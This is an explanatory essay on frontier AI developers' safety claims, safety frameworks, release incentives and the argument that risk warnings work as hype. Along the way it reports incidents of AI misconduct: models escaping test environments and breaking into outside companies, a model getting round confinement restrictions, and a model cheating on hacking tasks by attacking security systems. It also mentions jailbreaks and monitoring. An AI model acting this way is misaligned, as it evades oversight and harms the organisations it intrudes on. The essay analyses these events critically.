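# AI developers' safety claims, and whether public warnings about AI risk feed hype

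## What safety claims, risk warnings and hype are

Frontier developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. Critics accuse the companies of overstating how safe their models are and of releasing them too early. Critics, sometimes the same ones, also say the companies exaggerate how dangerous AI could become, because warnings that it could threaten humanity make it sound powerful and worth paying for.

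A safety claim is a developer's public statement that a model's risks are low or that the developer keeps them to an acceptable level. A risk warning is a public statement, by a developer or anyone else, that AI could cause severe harm, now or later. Developers make most of their safety claims on the day they release a model, after a largely private process.

### How a model reaches the public

Training comes in two parts. In pretraining the model learns to predict text from a very large collection; in post-training the developer rewards the behaviour it wants. Outsiders learn little about either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the data in a few paragraphs, as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report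 its tests, risks and safeguards. This one runs to more than 200 pages.)

During training, the developer saves copies of the model and runs dangerous-capability evaluations on them, which test whether the model could help with serious harm such as building a biological weapon or attacking computer systems. Testers often use a "helpful-only" copy without safeguards, because safeguards that block answers about pathogens make it hard to measure how much the model could help. They compare the results with thresholds in the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold.

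Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one at the Critical level opens a route without precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deals with lesser harms outside the framework.

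Developers have to use judgement to get from test results to a verdict. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and the higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks for which Anthropic had set 0.80 as a notable score, and 0.58 on a virology quiz where experts averaged 0.221. On a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, it met every criterion for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may have passed CB-1 and treated it as if it had. For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on scientists' assessments. Biologists who worked with the model gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness. Two chemists rated it on a par with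 a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor and it tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic said it held its view of the chemical and biological risks "with some uncertainty".

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations and block some of them), and may restrict who gets access. Anthropic released the same model in two forms, as it had with the previous generation. Fable is available to everyone and has extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has fewer blocks. "The risk of the model" can therefore mean either what the model can do or what a customer can get out of it, and switching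 between the two meanings causes a lot of confusion.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without them, though the board can reverse the result. The late 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. Neither procedure gives an outside body a vote. Each developer also writes its own rules and can change them. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its model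 Astra came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. The law has some influence on these practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Models also do real work before their public release. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A safety review takes place between stages, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Problems can occur well before the last stage. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access.

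Outsiders see this process mainly through the system card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and found a recurring sequence. The developer compresses its internal results into scores and labels, ties the labels to its own framework, adds selected tables and caveats, and ends by calling release acceptable under stated conditions. The record of the decision mostly stays inside the company. OpenAI's framework allows it to redact or summarise what it publishes. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable and Mythos 5.1 in-house, while some outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, checked particular points. Outside access has grown recently. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess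 its models and safeguards from inside the company.

A card can also change after the model is released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 9 September the company expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It added a caution that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected health-related scores that had come from a misconfigured test.

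### Absolute, threshold and comparative claims

The strongest safety claim is that a model is absolutely safe. One serious accident would refute it, and developers seldom write it in their technical documents. Samadi calls absolute safety "the wrong scale" for judging them. Looser phrases can come close to the same claim. "Safe enough to deploy" sounds absolute, but its meaning depends on who decides what is enough.

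A developer makes a threshold claim when it says that a model's risk is within a limit the developer has set. It can say that the model lacks the dangerous ability, as Anthropic did for CB-2, or concede that the model has the ability but say that safeguards contain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is an example of the second approach. Two days before the release, the company announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, able with the right tools to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It also said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The first kind of claim needs evidence from capability tests, while the second needs evidence that the safeguards hold up against people trying to break them.

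Graded labels work in much the same way. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The new rating is still a safety claim, but a weaker one, and the company made the change voluntarily.

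Comparative claims rank a model against earlier ones. OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date". In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyberattack requests that used jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

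All of that can be true while the total risk goes up, because the newer model can also do more damage when it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra as better aligned than Sol, but also as the company's first model at the Critical level and as harder to monitor through its written reasoning. The choice of baseline matters too. On Anthropic's automated test of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5, so the company could have truthfully announced either progress or a step back. It reported both. A customer who hears "our safest model yet" and concludes that the model is safe has mistaken a comparative claim for an absolute one, even though the developer said nothing false. It is fair to ask whether developers count on that mistake, but that is a separate question from whether their figures are right.

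A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. It requires more than any of these claims. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", which implies that the company does not have them yet.

### Warnings before and after 2023

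Warnings about AI are older than the companies that now issue them. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and that Norbert Wiener warned less than a decade later that people might be unable to stop machines from pursuing their own objectives. Neither man had a product to sell, whereas Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, had an interest in the industry when he told a conference in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes the line as an example of such warnings and acknowledges that he may have been joking.

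Three later episodes come up again and again in the dispute:

- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who announced an AI company of his own that July. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, and no general pause followed.
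- **May 2023.** Those three, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, did sign a one-sentence statement along with hundreds of researchers and executives. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", it began, and it went on to compare that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **September 2026.** Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry should slow down, and that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Days earlier two former Anthropic safety researchers had complained in public that existential threats from AI were getting too little attention. In July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had turned out to have broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

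The texts differ greatly in their demands. The addressees of the pause letter would have lost six months of work by complying. The extinction statement named no company, date or measure, so a developer could sign it and keep training models. Amodei's warning falls somewhere between the two. It gives a mechanism and a period, so people will be able to check by the autumn of 2027 whether it came true. If it did not, he could still say that the "unless" condition had been met.

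### The two senses of hype

People who call a warning hype may mean that it is exaggerated. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, uses the word in this sense for claims about AI's performance or capabilities that lack support from sound experiments or rigorous theory. One of her examples is a 2017 claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that self-driving cars could be realised "right now". She also says that researchers and developers have a financial motive to exaggerate the speed and novelty of their work and play down its safety problems, because funders expect quick returns.

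"Hype" can also mean the excitement itself and the money that follows it. Michalec (2025) writes in *Will the bubble burst?* that collective excitement about an innovation "mobilises resources" and draws in new participants. Her full definition also includes exaggerated claims, and everyday usage combines the two meanings. They should be kept separate, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A rise in investment after a warning suggests that the warning attracted attention, but finding out whether it was true requires testing the models.

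A developer can profit from a risk warning without exaggerating the risk, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 shows. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it has released, and it gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1 because of what an attacker could do with those capabilities. It also offers all its enterprise customers Claude Security, a product that uses the same capabilities to scan their code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. Even if every test result behind the warning is accurate, a bank that reads it has a good reason to buy the product, since it would rather find the holes in its software before somebody else does.

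In an interview by Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, the political scientist Jascha Bareis observed that criticising a sensational claim about AI also publicises it and takes up attention that other problems need. If that is right, many statements about AI, including sceptical ones, count as hype in the sense of attracting attention, and calling a statement hype in that sense is a much weaker accusation than saying it exaggerates.

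### Whether a company can overstate both safety and danger

A company can overstate its models' safety and exaggerate AI's risks without contradicting itself, because safety claims are mostly about the model on sale and warnings are mostly about later ones. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra's safeguards sufficient and closed by saying that the models that follow "will demand more of us". The company could be too generous about Astra and too gloomy about its successors, or the reverse, or right about both. Overstating Astra's safety and its successors' danger would both help OpenAI sell its products, because buyers want a safe product from a company that will be powerful in the future.

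The charges that developers overstate safety and exaggerate risk conflict when both are made about the same model at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release, then put one on general sale with new guardrails in June 2026, just over a week after confidentially filing to go public. These positions are consistent only if the guardrails made the model safe enough to release. Anthropic overstated the model's safety if the guardrails are weak, and overstated the risk if the model was never that dangerous. A critic may suspect either, but the more they insist that the model's dangerous abilities were invented, the less they can complain that its release gave those abilities to the wrong people.

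A warning and a safety claim can also come to cover the same kind of system as developers release new models. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, but that systems capable of doing so were coming soon. Less than a year and a half later it was selling a model at the Critical level and vouching for its safeguards. It was now making a safety claim about the kind of system it had warned about, and judging whether it overstated either requires looking at what changed in between.

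However, a weak model can do harm because people believe it is strong. Thais argues that overestimating what AI can do exposes the public to dangerous technology, for instance when an unreliable system sorts patients or allocates welfare benefits. A critic concerned about such harms can consistently say that developers exaggerate what their models can do and understate the risk of using them.

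## The charge that developers overstate safety and release too early, and their answer

The charge that developers overstate safety and release models too early is mostly an argument about incentives. Set out in steps, it runs:

- Premise 1: Competition rewards the developer that releases first.
- Premise 2: Developers design the tests of their own models and judge the results.
- Premise 3: Outsiders can rarely check the tests or the judgement.
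- Conclusion: Safety claims will tend to be rosier than the evidence, and developers will tend to cut testing short.

Several of these critics used to work at the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He objected more to the race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than to the testing of any one model. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Campaigners make the argument too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine complaints about Anthropic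 from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked for the campaign group Encode.

### How well the premises hold up

Developers largely accept that competition pushes them to rush. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing the whole field, in case they were needed later. Karpf (2026) goes further in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calling the race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He sees no reason to let the industry police itself.

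Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This may well happen, but it depends on recruits and customers being able to see the practice. They can see that a company publishes a long system card, but they can't easily tell whether it cut a test from six weeks to three. Competition of this kind therefore rewards safety claims as well as safety, which gives critics another reason for concern.

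A small example of a developer marking its own work comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of building an in-house method that would find ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It gave itself until January 2027, and in October it announced that it had succeeded. The goal was fairly specific and the announcement may be quite right. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this kind of thing companies "checking their own homework" and point to its poor record in other industries. (Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI.)

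Brundage and colleagues also note that most outside assessments use public information, which seldom reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They add that when a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The Financial Times reported that even Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The claim that outsiders lack access was stronger in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared, than it is now. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI has announced similar assessments. Both companies volunteered, however, and Amodei himself wants governments to make the practice compulsory.

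The premises imply that developers have a motive and an opportunity to overstate safety, but they don't establish how large the overstatement is. Developers also have a reason to avoid overstating safety, since a company whose model causes a disaster will lose customers and face lawsuits. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the damage the company itself bears.

### A worked example

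The figures in this example are invented. A developer is deciding whether to test a model for another month. The delay would cost it $200 million in sales, but the extra testing would find faults that would otherwise cause, on average, $500 million of damage. The developer would bear only 20% of that damage, through lawsuits, refunds and lost business. The rest would fall on others, such as a hospital whose computers stop working.

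The test is worth running for society because it costs $200 million and saves $500 million. But the developer would pay the full $200 million and save itself only $100 million, so it skips the test, leaving society $300 million worse off. This can happen without anyone at the company being dishonest or reckless, as long as they count only the company's own costs. Once the company has skipped the test, it also has a reason to describe the testing it did as adequate.

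In general, the developer tests when *s* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *s* is the share of the damage it bears, *D* is the expected damage the test prevents and *C* is the cost of the test. Here *s* has to exceed 200/500, or 40%. If a liability law raised the developer's share to 50%, skipping the test would cost it an expected $250 million, so it would test.

The developer's decision depends on the share of the damage it expects to pay for in practice. If the law made it liable for everything but only a third of the damage ever led to a successful claim, it would pay for about 33% and would still skip the test. Liability also works worst for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. The European Union is about to try a stronger form of liability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the EU will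 treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, which means that an injured person will not have to prove the maker was careless.

A rule requiring every developer to test for the extra month would lower the cost of testing. Suppose that $150 million of the $200 million in lost sales would go to a rival that launched during the month. If the rival also has to wait, it cannot take those sales, and the cost falls to $50 million.

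| Situation | Cost of testing to the developer | Damage it saves itself | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | $200 million | $100 million | Skips the test |
| Developer bears 50% of the damage | $200 million | $250 million | Tests |
| Every developer must test | $50 million | $100 million | Tests |

A promise between companies is less reliable than a rule because each company can gain by breaking it. Suppose two identical developers are each deciding whether to test before launching. Compared with both skipping the test, each is $50 million better off if both test. If only one tests, it is $100 million worse off and the other gains $150 million in customers. Each therefore does better by launching without the test, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both tested than if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's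 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the real companies.

A way out requires a means of checking that other developers have kept their word, and a penalty if they have not. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a shared rule, from weakest to strongest: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor that makes all developers pause if one model fails, and a legal duty to test models and pause if they fail. Agreements among competitors can raise antitrust problems, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of prosecution could deter even useful cooperation.

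### Learning from limited release

OpenAI's main defence of releasing models early is that developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn from laboratory tests. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and use what goes wrong with one to make the next safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI were going to arrive in one sudden jump, it would make sense to treat today's weak systems with great caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But if AI improves step by step, it says, each system is practice for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release, has disputed this history, arguing that GPT-2 deserved the caution and that its gradual release was already iterative deployment.

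There is good evidence that using a model reveals problems its developers didn't expect. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and reported about two years later that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". People who design a test can look only for the abuses they have thought of.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case. The company had given some of its staff a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model got round restrictions meant to confine it, and existing tests had not predicted this behaviour. Earlier models had usually given up when something blocked them. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions, because each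 action could look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. The company judged the cases they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

This is a strong argument for limited release, which is narrower than early release. The users were employees, and OpenAI was watching them and could turn the model off. A launch to the general public has fewer of these protections, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot take them back. Limits can also fail. On 21 July, the day after publishing its account, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

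The argument also assumes that each step is small. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Amodei believes AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because AI now helps build its successors. If he is right, each model will differ more from the one before, and developers will learn less about the new one by watching the old one.

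### Bad news in print, and models held back

Developers point out that they publish unflattering findings. OpenAI did not have to describe the failures of its long-running model in such detail, and Anthropic volunteered its higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models. But readers see only the faults a company chooses to disclose, and cannot tell what share of all its faults these are. Some disclosures also help to sell the next product. OpenAI, for example, reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating next to a clean result for Astra, the model it was launching.

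A company can also be frank with one audience and less frank with another. Calvin criticizes, among other things, Anthropic's letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems. Anthropic wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Yet it cited incidents of this kind when it raised its risk estimate. After sending the letter, Anthropic backed away from it, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

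Companies have also given up time and money. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks after the July break-ins, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed other choices that he said had cost the company a great deal, including delaying Mythos, placing strict safeguards on biology and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

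This record rules out the crude version of the charge, that developers release everything as soon as they can, but it is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than it first appears. The US government caused some of the delays. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's pauses in training came after something had gone wrong. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with real sacrifices but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled it to act. A company that pauses releases can still train models and use them internally, and Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

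### Whether restraint helps less careful rivals

Other companies can also build powerful AI, so Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, they would carry on and the most capable models would come from less careful developers or authoritarian states. Anthropic would also lose influence over the rest of the industry, since Amodei believes a company is best able to move others towards good practice when it leads.

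Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument when the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Calvin objects that the new version abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. In a June 2026 statement reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Anthropic said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

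This argument has some force. In the invented example, a developer that tests when its rivals don't loses customers to them, and the public ends up using an untested product. But the argument justifies carrying on only if the rivals are close behind and less careful, and if the company does more to make the field safer than to speed it up. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Karpf observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive deplores. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, and if all of them find it convincing, none of them stops. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the companies' appeals for help by saying "They could just stop", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

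The argument is much weaker as an objection to longer testing than as an objection to leaving the race. A developer that delays a finished model by a month loses sales, but its researchers can keep working on the next one. Anthropic's pause on releases is somewhat at odds with the idea that acting alone helps nobody, although it is a much smaller step than the halt to training Kaplan had in mind.

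Anyone who defends a company this way also accepts the critics' first premise, that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. That premise is a good reason to want rules that bind everyone, so critics and developers are closer on the remedy than they sound. They disagree mainly about how far to trust the companies until such rules exist.

### The view that caution is the real cost

David Sacks thinks the industry and its critics are both too fearful. Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. He rejects the claim that competition is the problem. In August 2025 he called the "current state of vigorous competition" healthy, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Bove (2026) reported in *America could 'lose the AI race'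 because of too much 'pessimism'* that at Davos the following January, Sacks described pessimism about AI as a "self-inflicted injury".

His main concern is China. In June 2026 he put the American lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that a country that falls behind struggles to catch up, because software developers build on the leading platform and then stay there. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also believe that America's advantage depends on letting people build.

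On Sacks's view, the worked example should also count what the public loses by waiting. If a month without the model costs its users and the country more than $300 million on top of the developer's lost sales, the extra test does society more harm than good and the developer is right to skip it. This point is reasonable, and it means the dispute is partly about quantities that are very hard to estimate. But delaying a model's sale by a month does not shorten a national lead by a month if research continues in the meantime.

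Sacks does not dismiss every danger. In June he described Mythos as being "at the level of a cyber weapon", but said there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The July break-ins then provided some evidence that developers could lose control of their models during tests, though the damage was small. His view hardly changed, and in September he said, "I think this is becoming a panic," in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

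That month he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down and should stop asking for anything in return. Constantin reported that he opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and that he opposed any approval process that would override product liability, which he said already disciplines the companies, along with market pressure. In the terms of the example, he is claiming developers already bear enough of the damage to make adequate testing worth their while. That might be true of ordinary faults, but it is harder to believe of a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible. He also advised the companies simply to agree not to build superintelligence, but Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid that agreement.

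Sacks also objects to a regulator, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. He predicts that models will wait in long queues for approval while China imposes no such constraint. Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers compete vigorously under safety rules, and that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than America's. Kahn's reply answers the claim that regulation kills competition, but not the worry about queues, which matter more for a product that may be out of date within months.

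### What each side predicts

If the critics are right, we would expect mistakes and omissions in system cards to mostly favour the developer, and evaluators with deep access to find serious problems that the cards left out. We would also expect companies to shorten testing when a rival is about to launch, and to loosen their commitments when keeping them becomes expensive.

The developers' account implies that they sometimes overestimate risk and sometimes underestimate it, and that most failures become public because the company reported them. It also implies that companies widen access to a model only after fixing the problems found during limited use, and that they delay some releases even when a competitor does not. Sacks's view implies that models held back as dangerous will do little harm once more people have them, that courts can deal with the harm they do cause, and that cautious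 developers will fall behind bolder ones, especially those in China.

Much of what has happened so far fits more than one of these accounts. Anthropic loosened its policy, as critics would expect, but a company that sincerely believed that stopping alone helps less careful rivals would do the same. Cases in which safety and sales clearly conflict are more informative, and Anthropic's pause on releases could become one. The critics' prediction will have been wrong if a competitor launches a stronger model and Anthropic still waits until its safeguards are ready, but right if Anthropic resumes within days without new safety evidence.

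## The view that warnings about AI risk feed hype

The charge that developers' warnings help them to sell AI comes in several versions. They differ a good deal, but most of them use some or all of these steps:

1. A warning of catastrophe implies that AI is very powerful, or soon will be.
2. Customers and investors infer that anything so powerful must be worth a lot of money.
3. The companies therefore attract attention and capital.
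4. They use these to build stronger AI faster, or to get rules that suit them.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle a few work emails.

### From danger to money

Danger does not always imply power. A weak program can do harm if people trust it, and a model that is far from all-powerful could help a terrorist with a weapon. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the misuse of language models and biological design tools as an example of this more modest warning. Predictions of extinction or an AI takeover do imply great power, though. The better objection to the first step is that this power may be real, in which case the warning attracts attention without exaggerating.

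A warning might also put buyers off. Although the computer scientist Cal Newport wants the warnings to stop, he gives a good example of this in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about it while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He means to show how absurd the AI companies' behaviour is, but the announcement would be terrible for sales, and nobody would mistake it for clever marketing.

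A defender of the hype argument could reply that catching fire is unrelated to a truck's purpose, whereas the ability to find security flaws makes a model both useful and dangerous. This reply works for warnings about misuse, such as Anthropic's about Claude Mythos, but less well for warnings that developers may lose control of their models, because a model that ignores its instructions is a worse product.

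The companies' paid advertising doesn't rely on fear either. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The adverts he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. Companies may pitch to investors differently.

Of the claims behind this view, the claim that warnings attract investment most needs evidence and has the least. Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) nearly octupled from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the increase. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investors and the rush of development that followed gave people more to worry about. The dates fit, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, four months before the letter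 calling for a pause. Serazio notes that investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars since that letter. But many better models have also appeared since then, so the order of events doesn't show whether investors were responding to the letter or to the models. Still, the ChatGPT explanation doesn't show that warnings added nothing, and the $25.2 billion figure predates the much louder warnings of 2026.

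Finally, a frightened government may restrict a technology instead of helping its makers, as the United States did when it put export controls on Anthropic's models. Swoboda and colleagues think deliberately playing up future dangers would be risky for a company because it would probably lead to more regulation of present products. That is a good reason to doubt that companies intended their warnings to speed up AI development, though the warnings could still have that effect.

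### Criti-hype, and two sides of one coin

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His main targets were critics of technology, not the companies selling it. Someone who warns that targeted advertising can control people's minds, for example, accepts the advertising company's claim that its product works and objects only to how it is used.

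After ChatGPT's release, Vinsel returned to the theme in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*. He argued that technology bubbles depend on stories about the future, that the early stories are almost always wrong, and that people in a bubble overestimate the "promises and potencies" of new systems. A year later, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that academics who denounce the harms of technology tend to study whatever is newest and most hyped instead of what is already hurting people. Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* was among those that applied his term to predictions of human extinction.

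Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, applies this view to Anthropic's staff. He discusses Jacob Coxon, who has resigned, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there and puts the chance of AI-driven extinction within a decade above 10%. Seymour doesn't doubt that both believe what they say, but he thinks they exaggerate by misusing the word "goal". In his view, a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He says researchers attribute goals to a model because this helps them predict its behaviour, then treat those goals as real causes that could give rise to further goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

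Seymour may be right about what a goal is, but the risk depends on what the models do. The agents behind the July break-ins did the same damage whether they had goals or only behaved as if they did.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who co-wrote *The AI Con*, object to both AI optimists and pessimists. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender calls doomerism "another kind of AI hype". "Doomers" expect AI to destroy humanity and "boosters" expect it to solve humanity's problems, but she calls them "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that AI is real, imminent and inevitable. Hanna adds that many of them are the same people or move in the same circles.

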